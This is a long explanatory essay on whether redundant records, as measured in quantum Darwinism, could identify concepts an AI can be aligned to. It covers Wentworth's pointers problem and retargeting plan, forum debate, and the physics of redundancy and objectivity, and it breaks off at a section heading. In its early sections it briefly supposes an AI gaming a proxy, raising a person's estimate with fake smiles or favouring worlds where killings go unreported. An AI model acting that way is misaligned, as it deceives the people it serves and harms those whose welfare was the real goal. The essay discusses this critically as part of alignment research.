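# Redundant records as a test of which concepts an AI can be aligned to

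## What an alignment target is and why objectivity might matter

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. An alignment target is the concept or goal they want it to pursue or respect, such as human welfare or the wishes of a particular user. To align an AI to a concept, its makers need it to have that concept in a form close to their own, and they need a way to tell whether it does.

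One proposal for meeting that need borrows a test from physics. Physicists who study how the everyday world arises from quantum mechanics have suggested that a property is objective when its surroundings carry many copies of the information about it, so that many observers can each read a different copy and agree. The same test might pick out concepts that an AI and its makers are bound to share, which would make them a sensible place to look for alignment targets. The proposal's usefulness depends largely on whether the things people care about pass the test. The temperature of a room very likely does, but it is harder to say whether kindness does.

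### Goals in one mind's concepts

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. A chess player looking at a board sees a pinned knight, while the software in a camera pointed at the same board has only a grid of brightness values. The instruction "protect the knight" is clear in the player's ontology, but it has no meaning in the camera's until somebody works out which patterns of brightness correspond to a knight. Such patterns exist in this case, but a concept in one ontology isn't guaranteed to have a counterpart in another.

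John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out what this means for human values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). One of his examples is a smiling face. Suppose a woman wants her brother to be happy. She infers how he is from his face and voice. His happiness is a latent variable in her model of the world, meaning that she uses it to explain what she observes but doesn't observe it directly. Her wish is about this latent variable, not the smile. If he smiles but is miserable, her wish is unmet even if she never finds out.

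Wentworth argues that most of what people value has this form. In his simplified picture, a person chooses actions to maximise E[u(Z)], the expected value of a utility function u whose inputs Z are latent variables in that person's own model. The person maximises an expected value because they never observe Z.

An AI trying to help the woman has two options, both bad. It can maximise her estimate of her brother's happiness, but a convincing fake smile is enough to raise that estimate. Wentworth gives a grimmer example in which an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds with mass graves on the news, so the AI ends up favouring worlds where the killings aren't reported. The AI can instead try to maximise the happiness itself, but then it has to know what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variable in her model. That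 variable may not exist in the AI's own, more accurate model, and if the AI adopts her model instead, it also adopts her mistakes.

Watching her for longer doesn't remove the difficulty. People care about strangers their choices will never affect, so no amount of data about those choices can show how much they care.

The pointers problem is to determine which latent variables in one model correspond to something in the world or in another model, and what they correspond to. Some correspond to nothing. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI that shares the wish has nothing to act on. Trees, by contrast, recur all over the Earth, and we can learn about others by examining one, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different model would recognise the pattern. Objectivity is of interest because it might let us distinguish concepts like trees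 from concepts like ghosts by examining the world, without first looking inside anyone's head. An AI's makers could then use such a test to learn which of their goals they could hope to hand over.

### Finding a target inside the AI

The test would be useful in a plan that Wentworth publishes a version of around the end of each year, most recently in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to do reliable interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. They would then look through the AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, and finally "retarget the search". The idea is that a capable AI contains some general process that looks for ways to reach a goal, and that an engineer who finds where the goal enters this process can write in a different one, expressed in concepts the AI already has. Shallow Review's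 field overview, *Natural abstractions*, describes this step as finding the components that act like a utility function and replacing calls to them with calls to the user's values.

The plan relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's standard illustration is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes worthless for prediction. Only the energy, the number of particles and the volume remain useful. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas and doesn't depend on how the observer thinks. If human values were like the energy of a gas, an AI trained on the same world would already have the concepts its makers wanted, and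 the remaining work would be to locate them.

Locating these concepts in a network is hard. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth complained that interpretability researchers tend to choose the unit of meaning in advance, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, instead of discovering it, and then find that the network looks hopelessly tangled. He also doubts that shared concepts would be enough for alignment. If networks develop human-like concepts anyway, ordinary training by reward might align them to the right ones. Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, even though he expected networks to develop such concepts, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

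The same comments contain sharp disagreement with the plan. The reader who quoted the passage accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on how a particular mind works, such as "love" and "humor", which may be much less natural to an AI than to humans. A second critic attacks the retargeting step, arguing that a mind's values are spread across many habits, drives and principles, with no single place that holds a goal. The critic asks what edit could make a person alone on an island spend fifty years on one problem in number theory without ever wondering why. A third participant replied that people can already plan quite well for goals they don't hold by imagining that they hold them, which suggests that planning can be separated from goals more easily than the critic thinks. The critic became slightly more optimistic about well-defined research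 problems, but not about human values.

Nobody has carried out the plan. Wentworth describes natural latents, his mathematical account of which concepts can carry over between minds, as a major step with more work left to do. He considers the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment wide open.

### Entropy and mutual information

Talk of "copies of information" needs a unit, and both the physicists and the alignment theorists use the bit. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is

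H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all the values X can take. For a fair coin this gives −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1, so one toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. A two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

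I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that X still has, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a card. The card is a record, a part of the world whose state carries information about something else. A reader of the card has no uncertainty left, so the mutual information between card and coin is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Ann writes down the wrong face one time in ten, the reader is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the card carries 0.53. A card about some other coin carries nothing.

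Now suppose Ann writes two accurate cards. Each carries one bit about the coin, and together they still carry only one bit, because there is only one bit to know about the coin. The second card adds nothing for someone who has read the first, but it lets a second person reach the same answer without consulting the first reader.

Ann could also spread the information differently. She tosses a second coin in private, writes its result on card A, and writes on card B whether the two coins matched. Neither card alone reveals anything about the first coin, but anyone who holds both can work out its result. Any test of objectivity that counts copies has to distinguish this arrangement from the one with two plain cards.

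Mutual information is a stricter measure than correlation. Suppose a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only its square is published. The square has zero correlation with the number but still carries about 0.92 of its 1.58 bits. Wentworth makes the same point in *The Plan − 2023 Version* with a device that holds secrets and leaks radio signals. If the leak has zero correlation with the secrets, an adversary with better statistics than the engineer may still extract them, but if it has zero mutual information with them, no adversary can learn anything from it. He wants alignment to have definitions that likewise hold up however hard something optimises against them. Mutual information is limited as a guide to values, because it measures how much a record reveals about something and takes no account of whether anyone cares about that thing.

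### Where the proposal comes from

No single work appears to make the full argument from redundant records to the choice of an alignment target. The parts of the argument come from an essay, a comment on a research review and a short exchange between forum users.

The essay is *Quantum Darwinism, social constructs, and the scientific method*, which Pavel Chvykov posted no later than May 2024. He writes on the forum LessWrong as pchvykov and describes himself as an AI researcher with a recent physics doctorate from MIT. He starts from quantum Darwinism, the theory that properties become objective because the environment holds many copies of information about them, and suggests that social facts have a similar basis. Money, for example, has value because enough people hold matching views of it, and he puts nations and moral doctrines in the same category.

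Chvykov's most useful example is a group of people who all observe one another. With 100 people, there are about 10,000 observations. For hair colour, everyone who looks at Eve reports brown, so one label on Eve can replace a hundred reports, and 100 labels can replace the reports for the whole group. For kindness, Bob finds Alice kind and Eve finds her mean, and Chvykov concludes that the 10,000 reports usually can't be reduced to labels on people. Accents are in between. Most Americans will say that Bob has one and most Britons will say that he doesn't, so the reports fall into large clusters.

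Chvykov does not mention AI, and he says he has not managed to make the parallels rigorous. When a reader suggested the name "social quantum darwinism", he replied that it sounded about right. His example is discouraging for anyone hoping to find human values among the objective properties, because kindness is much closer than hair colour to what people would want an AI to care about. But he offers the example as an intuition, without data. Researchers can measure how much people agree about who is kind.

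The physicist Jess Riedel connected quantum Darwinism to alignment research. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan had reviewed Wentworth's programme. They separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from what they called the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Riedel, a former student of Wojciech Zurek, the leading figure in quantum Darwinism, commented that this resembled his own field. His work identifies special quantum variables by finding those recorded in many separate regions of space. He said the connection might be too tenuous, and noted that he looks for variables that behave classically, whether or not any thinking being would be interested in them. He also warned that both approaches depend on how one divides the world into parts. His comment links two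 definitions and doesn't mention values.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* did take that step, asking why anyone needs natural latents if the environment, including brains and AI databases, already stores the copies that make a property objective. The commenter used Schrödinger's cat as an example. One can tell whether the cat is alive from its brain waves, heartbeat, body heat or exhaled carbon dioxide, and instruments that measure any of these will agree. "Alive" and "dead" are therefore pointer states, the stable conditions that a system's surroundings record. (The name comes from the pointer on a measuring device and is unrelated to Wentworth's pointers problem.) The commenter then asked whether good and evil could be pointer states too. If so, the commenter wrote, they would be an objective characteristic that humans and AI understand in the same way, "and the alignment problem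 is already solved!"

Another participant replied that this seemed to amount only to the claim that if someone can build a classical detector of good and evil, then good and evil are objective in the classical sense.

The reply is correct, and it greatly weakens the suggestion. Instruments for the cat exist because living and dead bodies differ in heat, breath and electrical activity, and biologists knew what to measure. Nobody has said what a detector of evil would respond to. An engineer could train a classifier on people's moral verdicts, but it would detect verdicts, and its makers would have settled the difficult part when they chose whose verdicts to use. Still, the cat's case is strong because several instruments, measuring different physical signals, independently give the same result, and we can ask whether any moral concept has several such signals. "This person is in pain" might,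 and "this law is just" might not.

### Three separate questions

The commenter's "already solved" also runs together three questions that can have different answers.

A concept is findable if an AI trained on the same world would come to have it and people could identify it inside the AI. Redundant records bear most directly on whether a concept is findable, and the physics and the mathematics of natural latents are both relevant to this question.

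An alignment target should be safe to aim at. An AI that pursues a target hard will change the world, including the records anyone would use to recognise the target. Smiles, for example, are easy to find and leave many records, but an AI that maximised them could do great harm.

An alignment target can be objective and still be wrong to aim at. In 1850, a Virginian's legal status as a slave was recorded in deeds, tax rolls and court files, and any literate observer could have learned it from any of them. Observers would have agreed on that status, but their agreement gave no one a reason to uphold it.

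The little research that exists is mostly about findability. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions, and few of them have written about quantum Darwinism. Most of the evidence relevant to the proposal therefore comes from researchers working on other problems, including physicists simulating how environments store information and machine-learning researchers comparing separately trained networks.

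## How physics measures objectivity by counting records

Two people can usually look at the same everyday object without changing it. If Ann reads a thermometer and Bob reads it after her, they see the same number. If they measure an electron instead, Ann's measurement can change what Bob finds. Quantum Darwinism is an attempt to explain why thermometers and chairs behave so differently from the particles they consist of, and its test for objectivity comes from that explanation.

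An electron has a property called spin, which an experimenter can measure along any direction. A vertical measurement gives "up" or "down", and a horizontal one gives "left" or "right". Suppose the spin is up. Ann doesn't know this and happens to measure horizontally. She gets left or right with equal probability, and the spin now points the way she found it. It is no longer up, so when Bob then measures vertically, he has only an even chance of finding "up".

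An observable is a measurable quantity, and two observables commute when measuring one doesn't disturb the other. Vertical and horizontal spin, for example, don't commute. Observers who measure a system directly will therefore reach lasting agreement only if they all choose observables that commute. Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek conclude in *Environment as a Witness* that an observer who doesn't know which observable to choose can't, in general, discover a system's state by measuring it directly without changing it.

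### Decoherence and pointer states

Everyday objects are never alone, because light and air strike them constantly. To see what this does, take a system with two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, in the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A measurement would find 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². A superposition differs from mere ignorance about which state the system is in, because its two parts can interfere with each other like overlapping waves. Now let one piece of the environment, initially in the state |e⟩, interact with the system:

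(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|e⟩ → α|0⟩|e₀⟩ + β|1⟩|e₁⟩.

The environment's state has come to depend on the system's. Physicists say that the environment monitors the system, though no mind is involved. The interaction multiplies the interference by the overlap ⟨e₀|e₁⟩, which is 1 if the two environment states are identical and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. When many pieces of the environment interact with the system, their overlaps multiply, so fifty pieces with an overlap of 0.9 each leave about half a percent of the interference. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence.

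Some states remain stable when a system interacts with its environment. For example, a system that starts in |0⟩ stays in |0⟩ however many pieces of the environment interact with it. These stable states are called pointer states, and the observable that distinguishes them is the pointer observable. The form of the interaction determines which states are stable. Since forces usually depend on distance, the pointer states of ordinary objects tend to have definite positions.

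A short argument in Zurek (2014), in *Quantum Darwinism, classical reality, and the randomness of quantum jumps*, shows why an environment can't record just anything. Suppose an interaction leaves two system states u and v as they were, but puts a recording device into the states A_u and A_v respectively. Quantum evolution preserves overlaps, so

⟨u|v⟩ = ⟨u|v⟩⟨A_u|A_v⟩.

If u and v overlap at all, we can divide both sides by ⟨u|v⟩ and get ⟨A_u|A_v⟩ = 1. The device then ends in the same state either way and has recorded nothing. Only states with zero overlap can leave different records and survive the recording. Up and down have zero overlap, but up and left don't. This is why copying pointer states is compatible with the no-cloning theorem, which says that no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

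### Reading the environment instead of the system

Decoherence alone doesn't produce agreement, because an observer who measures the wrong observable will still disturb a decohered system. But people rarely measure things directly. *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (Riedel and Zurek, 2011) gives the example of looking at a chair. Our eyes absorb photons that have already bounced off the chair, so looking doesn't change its state. Two people absorb different photons, which are separate fragments of the environment. Measurements on separate fragments always commute, so neither person can spoil the other's result.

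*Objective properties from subjective quantum states* (Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek, 2004) defines a property of a system as objective if many observers can access it at the same time, find out what it is without prior knowledge, and reach a consensus about it without prior agreement. The definition concerns only what observers can do, and doesn't assume that the property existed before anyone looked. In that respect it follows Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who counted a quantity as an element of reality if someone could predict it with certainty without disturbing the system.

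Multiple copies satisfy all three parts. Observers all have access because each can have a copy. An observer who doesn't know what to measure can try different measurements on different fragments and compare the results, since a bad choice spoils only the fragment, not the system. Consensus follows if all the fragments carry information about the same observable, but this needs a proof.

### Completeness and redundancy

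To count copies, Ollivier and colleagues divide the environment into N subsystems, such as individual photons. A fragment is any collection of them. They write Î_m(σ) for the most information about an observable σ that any measurement on m typical subsystems can provide. An imprint of σ is complete if

Î_N(σ) ≈ H(σ),

meaning that someone with the whole environment could remove nearly all uncertainty about σ. Its redundancy is

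R_δ(σ) = N/m_δ(σ),

where m_δ(σ) is the smallest number of subsystems that hold all but a fraction δ of the information available from the whole environment. Suppose a million photons have bounced off a chair and any thousand of them provide 90% of the available information about its position. With δ = 0.1, the redundancy is 1,000, so a thousand people could each locate the chair from their own photons.

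Completeness on its own hardly narrows the field. Consider a spin whose environment of N other spins holds perfect copies of its vertical direction. The joint state is

(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + |1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2,

with 0 for up and 1 for down. Anyone who measures a single environment spin vertically learns the system's vertical spin. But someone who holds all N environment spins could measure them horizontally instead and count the lefts. If the count is even, the system's horizontal spin is right, and if it is odd, it is left. The environment therefore contains complete information about two observables that don't even commute. With suitable measurements on the whole environment, the same is true of every other direction.

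If one environment spin is missing, the remaining spins still reveal the vertical direction, but they reveal nothing about the horizontal one, because the missing spin could make the count odd or even. The environment holds N copies of the vertical information but only one copy of the horizontal information, spread over all the spins. The horizontal information is like Ann's two cards when neither meant anything without the other.

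### Why observers end up with the same observable

The central theorem of Ollivier and colleagues concerns the set of all observables with complete and highly redundant imprints. It states that this set has a single most detailed member, π, and that for any observable σ in the set,

Î_m(σ) = I(σ:π)

for fragments large enough to reveal π but still much smaller than the environment. In words, a fragment reveals exactly as much about σ as one could work out from knowing π.

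To prove this for perfect records, suppose one fragment reveals an observable A and a separate fragment reveals B. Reading a perfect record of A can affect the joint state of system and environment in the same way as measuring A directly, and likewise for B. Since readings of separate fragments commute, A and B must commute. Vertical and horizontal spin don't commute, so they can't both have redundant imprints.

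Second, because A and B commute, we can combine them into a more detailed observable whose value is the pair of their values. A fragment that reveals both A and B also reveals the pair, so the pair belongs to the set too. Third, we repeat the pairing with every other observable in the set. The result is π, and every other member is a coarser version of it. For example, if scattered light reveals which square centimetre of a table a coin is on, it also reveals which half of the table.

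The theorem doesn't guarantee that π is interesting. If a system leaves no trace on its environment, the only member of the set is a trivial observable with the same value in every state. The theorem also takes the division into subsystems as given. The copies of A and B might be in overlapping fragments, but Ollivier and colleagues show in their companion paper that A and B still commute if the product of their redundancies exceeds N. In an environment of 10,000 subsystems, more than 100 copies of each is enough. The companion paper also shows that, if the correlations last, highly redundant observables are the system's pointer observables.

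An observer with a small fragment has little choice about what to learn. Even if Ann wants to know the horizontal spin, her best strategy is to find the vertical spin and infer what she can from it. This is attractive to anyone looking for concepts that different minds are bound to share, because the interaction between the system and its surroundings determines what the observers can learn.

However, the theorem depends largely on observables that don't commute. Any two everyday properties, such as a person's height and kindness, do commute, so the first step of the proof excludes neither. Counting copies can still separate everyday properties that leave many traces from those that leave few, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a sharp division between them.

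### A model with fifty environment spins

Ollivier and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation of one spin interacting with 50 others. Each interaction depends on the system's vertical spin, which makes vertical spin the pointer observable. The system starts in an equal superposition of up and down. They then calculated the redundancy, with δ = 0.1, of the observables

σ(μ) = cos(μ)σ_z + sin(μ)σ_x,

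where σ_z is vertical spin, σ_x is horizontal spin and μ is the angle by which the measured direction tilts away from the vertical.

A redundant imprint requires H₂(cos²(μ/2)) ≤ δ, where μ is the tilt angle and H₂(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone who knows the vertical spin can guess the tilted one and will be wrong with probability sin²(μ/2). At a tilt of 0.23 radians, or about 13 degrees, the guess is wrong 1.3% of the time, which leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the most that δ allows. Only observables within this angle of the pointer observable leave redundant records. At 45 degrees, the guess is wrong about 15% of the time, and a small fragment provides only 0.4 of the 1 bit needed to determine the tilted spin, while at 90 degrees it provides no information about that spin.

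In the simulation, redundancy peaked sharply around the vertical, in close agreement with this limit. A stronger interaction changed the number of copies at the peak but not which observables had them. The width of the peak depends on the tolerance. With δ = 0.01, the limit would be a little over 3 degrees. Observers could eventually get all the available information about the vertical spin by measuring the environment spins one at a time in random directions, because there were so many copies that it didn't matter if most of the measurements were poor.

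### Sunlight on a grain of dust

Fifty spins are a long way from a lit room. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated what happens when light from a single direction falls on a small sphere in a superposition of two positions. Each photon scatters slightly differently depending on where the sphere is. One photon reveals almost nothing, but the effect accumulates, and after a time t the remaining interference is governed by the factor Γ = exp(−t/τ), where τ is the decoherence time. Once t is much longer than τ, a fraction f of the photons, if it is less than half of them, carries the information

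I ≈ ln 2 − ½Γ^f.

The unit here is the nat, and ln 2 nats equal one bit. If we set I equal to (1 − δ) ln 2 and solve for 1/f, we get the redundancy:

R_δ ≈ (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)].

The number of copies grows in proportion to time, since new photons keep arriving and those already scattered keep their records. It depends only weakly on δ. Requiring 99% of the information instead of 90% roughly halves the count. Riedel and Zurek report that one microsecond of sunlight makes about 100 million copies of the location of a dust grain one micrometre across.

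If the light arrives equally from all directions, as it would inside an oven, the grain still decoheres but no redundant copies are made, because the photons' directions, which would have carried the record, are already completely random. In their 2011 paper, Riedel and Zurek found that a light source covering more of the sky makes records less efficiently, but still makes them unless the illumination is perfectly uniform. Decoherence is therefore easier to achieve than objectivity, and a fact can have a lasting effect on its surroundings without leaving a record an observer could read.

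The figure of 100 million comes from a calculation that applies only to objects much smaller than the wavelength of the light, as Strasberg (2026) points out in *Redundant Records of the Past*. For visible light, that means objects smaller than a virus. A micrometre-sized grain is about twice as wide as a wavelength of green light, so the figure extrapolates beyond the formula's proper range. The records are also tiny shifts in the phase of the light waves, which human eyes can't detect, although larger objects do leave plenty of visible information in the colour and brightness of the light they reflect. Strasberg accepts that light carries redundant information, but argues that redundancy is necessary but not sufficient for objectivity, because observers must also be able to read the records.

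### Environments that lose their records

Ollivier and colleagues list four assumptions of the model behind these results. The system and all parts of the environment start in definite, uncorrelated states; the system doesn't change by itself; the environment doesn't change by itself; and every part of the environment interacts with the same observable of the system. Photons come close to meeting the requirements on the environment because they pass through one another without interacting. Air molecules decohere a chair very effectively but don't meet these requirements, because they then collide with each other. Zurek explains that the collisions scramble the information until no small fragment of the air contains it.

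Scrambling doesn't always destroy redundancy, however. In *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization*, Cao and Nussinov (2026) simulated a two-state system that first interacts with a group of spins and then leaves them to interact chaotically with one another. With one form of the initial interaction, the copies disappeared, and eventually only someone with more than half of the environment could learn anything about the system. With another form, the copies survived indefinitely, because the interaction made the environment's energy density depend on the system's state. As in Wentworth's box of gas, chaotic motion spreads energy around but can't change the total, so any large enough fragment can still be used to tell which state the system was in.

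Strasberg points out that the usual definitions compare the environment with the system's present state, while most of the records people use concern the past. Dinosaur bones, for example, are evidence that dinosaurs once existed. Similarly, a photon detector absorbs the photon it detects, so no photon is left to compare with the completed signal. When Strasberg counts records of past events, redundancy appears in a wider range of physical models, including some in which it is only temporary under the standard definition. This makes the test easier to apply outside the laboratory, where much of what people agree on has already happened.

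### Tests with superconducting circuits

Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) write in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* that earlier experiments showed only limited signs of the effect, in special states or with few environmental parts. They ran their own experiment on a chip of superconducting qubits, which are controllable two-state quantum systems.

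In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 12 qubits, two for the system and ten for the environment. They linked each environment qubit to the system through an operation with randomly chosen settings, so that the individual records were imperfect. They then measured the environment and reconstructed the system's state for each outcome. As they increased the environment from two qubits to six and then ten, the reconstructed states clustered more tightly around the two pointer states. An observer with a fragment of the environment could tell which pointer state the system was in by checking whether the fragment contained more zeros or more ones. Their curves for the information in fragments of this larger environment come from numerical calculations.

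They measured the information itself in a second experiment with nine qubits: one for the system, four for the environment, and four auxiliary qubits that could disturb the environment's records. When they tuned the operations to make nearly perfect copies and keep the auxiliary qubits from interfering, a single environment qubit provided about one bit, all the information there was about the pointer observable. A second or third qubit added almost nothing. The formula above gives a redundancy of four. With all four environment qubits, the information rose to 1.83 bits, against a theoretical maximum of two.

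The extra information, which two pointer states alone could not provide, comes from other correlations that quantum mutual information includes, such as the horizontal spin in the earlier example. Only someone holding the whole environment could use these correlations, so some physicists prefer a stricter condition on the joint state, called spectrum broadcast structure.

The experiments confirm that a suitable interaction produces the predicted pattern of information on real, noisy hardware. They can't establish how common such interactions are in nature, because the experimenters chose the operations. Strasberg says that very few natural systems follow the idealised model, and notes that Serge Haroche won a Nobel Prize partly for engineering one that does. The experiments also didn't test whether an observer with no prior knowledge of the property could discover it. The researchers knew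 the pointer states in advance, and they had to prepare the same state many times and reconstruct it in full to obtain the information values.

Real measurements also tend to involve an apparatus between the system and the environment. In *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording*, Tran, Tran and Ho (2026) analysed circuits in which the environment interacts only with the apparatus. Without noise, the environment gains as much accessible information as it would from the system directly, with the same redundancy. Noise that affects environment qubits independently does limited harm, since an observer can compensate by reading a larger fragment of the environment. But if the apparatus flips to the wrong value, the records made afterwards share the error, and an observer can't correct it even by reading the entire environment.

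Suppose the apparatus is wrong one time in ten before it leaves its first record. As with Ann's unreliable card, the environment then holds 0.53 bits of information about a one-bit system, no matter how many copies there are. Redundancy can still be very high, because R_δ compares a fragment with the whole environment. Only the completeness condition, which compares the environment with the system, would detect the problem.

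## Why many copies are not the same as independent evidence

If an apparatus errs before it makes its first record, it can fill the environment with copies of that one mistake. Physicists have found other ways a high count of copies can mislead. The usual measure of information includes correlations that no observer can read, and fragments of the environment may agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the system.

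### Correlations that no observer can read

Ollivier and colleagues counted only the information that some measurement on a fragment could provide. Finding the best measurement can be hard, and the standard calculation uses quantum mutual information instead:

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(SF),

where S is the system, F is a fragment and H is the quantum version of entropy. Physicists plot this quantity against the size of the fragment. If the curve rises quickly to H(S) and then stays flat, they conclude that the environment holds many copies of the information.

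For classical systems this would be right, because a fragment with H(S) bits about the system must be perfectly correlated with it. In quantum mechanics the quantity has two parts:

I(S:F) = χ + D.

The Holevo information χ is an upper limit on what measurements of the fragment can reveal about the pointer observable. The remainder D, called quantum discord, consists of correlations that separate measurements of the system and the fragment cannot extract. *Objectivity, basis ambiguity, and the classical simulability of concordant quantum computation* (2025) points out that a flat curve constrains only the sum of χ and D, so much of that sum may be discord. *Roads to objectivity* (Korbicz, 2021), a review of the competing definitions, adds that almost all quantum states have some discord. The founders of quantum Darwinism knew about this problem, since they had helped to invent the concept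 of discord.

Horodecki, Korbicz and Horodecki (2013), in *Quantum Origins Of Objectivity*, illustrated the danger with one system spin and one environment spin. Le and Olaya-Castro (2018), in *Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence is equivalent to Spectrum Broadcast Structure*, worked the example through for a mixture of two entangled states:

√p|00⟩ + √(1−p)|11⟩ with probability p, and
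√p|10⟩ + √(1−p)|01⟩ with probability 1−p.

With p = 0.9, the quantum mutual information is 0.68 bits. This equals the system's entropy, so the spins meet the standard criterion. But someone who measures the environment spin can learn only 0.21 bits about the pointer observable, and the other 0.47 bits are discord.

Horodecki and colleagues called their example inconclusive because the environment had only one part. Le and Olaya-Castro pointed to stronger cases, including a model by Pleasance and Garraway in which a two-state system interacts with a much larger environment. That model's curve had the expected flat stretch, but most of the information in it was discord.

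### Spectrum broadcast structure

Horodecki and colleagues therefore started from the definition of objectivity and asked which joint states of system and environment satisfy it. Their version requires that observers not disturb the system. Measuring the environment never changes the statistics of the system alone, so a standard that checked only those statistics would exclude nothing. They used a stricter standard, which they trace to Niels Bohr. Under it, a measurement does not disturb the system only if the whole joint state is unchanged after averaging over the possible results.

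The states they arrived at have what they call spectrum broadcast structure:

ρ = Σᵢ pᵢ |i⟩⟨i| ⊗ ρᵢ⁽¹⁾ ⊗ ρᵢ⁽²⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ ρᵢ⁽ᶠ⁾, with ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ρⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

Here ρ is the joint state, and ⊗ joins uncorrelated parts. The system is in pointer state i with probability pᵢ, and for each i, every fragment k has its own state ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The condition on the right means that an observer can identify i with certainty from any single fragment.

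The product form also means that fragments share only information about the system, a property Horodecki and colleagues call strong independence. They proved that spectrum broadcast structure guarantees objectivity, but they had to assume strong independence to prove the converse. Korbicz later explained that they added this assumption mainly to match the states they had found in particular models.

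Le and Olaya-Castro separated the two ingredients. Their condition for readable records, strong quantum Darwinism, is

I(S:F) = I_acc(S:F) = χ = H(S),

where I_acc is the most information that measurements can actually extract. It must hold for several separate fragments. In words, each fragment removes all uncertainty about the system, and everything it shares with the system is information an observer can read. They proved that a state has spectrum broadcast structure if and only if it satisfies both strong quantum Darwinism and strong independence.

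Physicists still use different versions of quantum Darwinism. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) uses Holevo information because a flat curve does not always imply spectrum broadcast structure. *Quantum Partial Information Decompositions, an Operational Order on Ensembles* (2026) uses the standard version.

### An error in the formula for independence

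Le and Olaya-Castro had written strong independence as

I(Eⱼ:Eₖ|S) = 0 for every pair of fragments,

meaning that no two fragments share any information once we know the state of the system. Feller, Roussel and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on "Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence"*, showed that checking pairs isn't enough.

The counterexample is classical. A system is 0 or 1, and each of three fragments shows 0, 1 or 2. If the system is 0, all the fragments show 0. If it is 1, they show 111, 122, 212 or 221 with equal probability. Any one fragment reveals the system's value, because it shows 0 only when the system is 0. Any two fragments are independent given that value. For example, if the system is 1 and the first fragment shows 2, the second is equally likely to show 1 or 2. But any two fragments determine the third, because the number of 1s is always odd when the system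 is 1.

The corrected condition covers all the fragments at once:

I(E₁,…,E_F|S) = Σₖ H(Eₖ|S) − H(E₁…E_F|S) = 0.

When the system in the counterexample is 1, the separate entropies add up to three bits but the joint entropy is two, leaving one bit of correlation that the pairwise formula misses. In their *Reply to Comment on "Strong Quantum Darwinism and Strong Independence"* (2021), Le and Olaya-Castro conceded that their formula was necessary but not sufficient. Their proofs had used the correct verbal definition, so the theorem still holds, and Feller and colleagues agree.

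Le and Olaya-Castro also argue that objectivity doesn't require strong independence. In one of their examples, the system is in state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, either every fragment shows 1 or every fragment shows 2, at random. If it is in state 2, either every fragment shows 3 or every fragment shows 4, again at random. Any observer can work out the system's state from one fragment, so the state is objective. The observers would also agree on which of the two possible numbers appeared, although that has nothing to do with the system.

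The argument works because each fragment identifies the system's state with certainty, so there are no errors for correlations between fragments to spread. Most evidence outside physics is less reliable, and when individual records are sometimes wrong, it matters a great deal whether they are wrong together.

### How many observers can use the copies

Even when the environment holds perfect copies of a system's state, observers may be unable to extract them. In *The meaning of redundancy and consensus in quantum objectivity*, Chisholm, Innocenti and Palma (2022) distinguish how many times the environment holds the information from how many observers can extract it. They define redundancy as the largest number of fragments the environment could be divided into with each fragment revealing the system's full state. Consensus is the largest number n for which a random division into n equal fragments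 would almost certainly have this property. Consensus can't exceed redundancy. The two are equal when the information is spread symmetrically through the environment, according to *The importance of using the averaged mutual information when quantifying quantum objectivity* (2024).

The number of copies and the consensus can also be very different. Suppose an environment contains 40 copies, each held jointly by four qubits, and anyone with only three of the four learns nothing from them. Someone who knew which qubits belonged together could supply 40 observers. But if two observers split the qubits at random, each has about a one in 16 chance of getting all of any given copy. About 8% of the time, an observer has no complete copy and learns nothing. Chisholm and colleagues require fragments to provide 99% of the information on average, so even two observers are too many and the consensus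 is 1.

Adding copies raises the consensus slowly, from 2 with 160 copies to 4 with 1,280. Less fragile storage gives a higher consensus. When each copy takes up three qubits, 128 copies give a consensus of 3 with the most fragile storage and 6 with a type that still reveals a little after a qubit goes missing. Chisholm and colleagues expect very large environments to reach high consensus even in the worst case. They say this kind of storage arises naturally when parts of the environment interact, as colliding air molecules do.

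They argue that consensus is the better measure of objectivity. It is also more relevant to concepts that different minds are supposed to discover, since an observer who doesn't yet know what to look for can't choose the right pieces in advance. But their calculation assumes that every equal division is equally likely, whereas real observers tend to collect pieces that are close together.

### Counting fragments that are good enough alone

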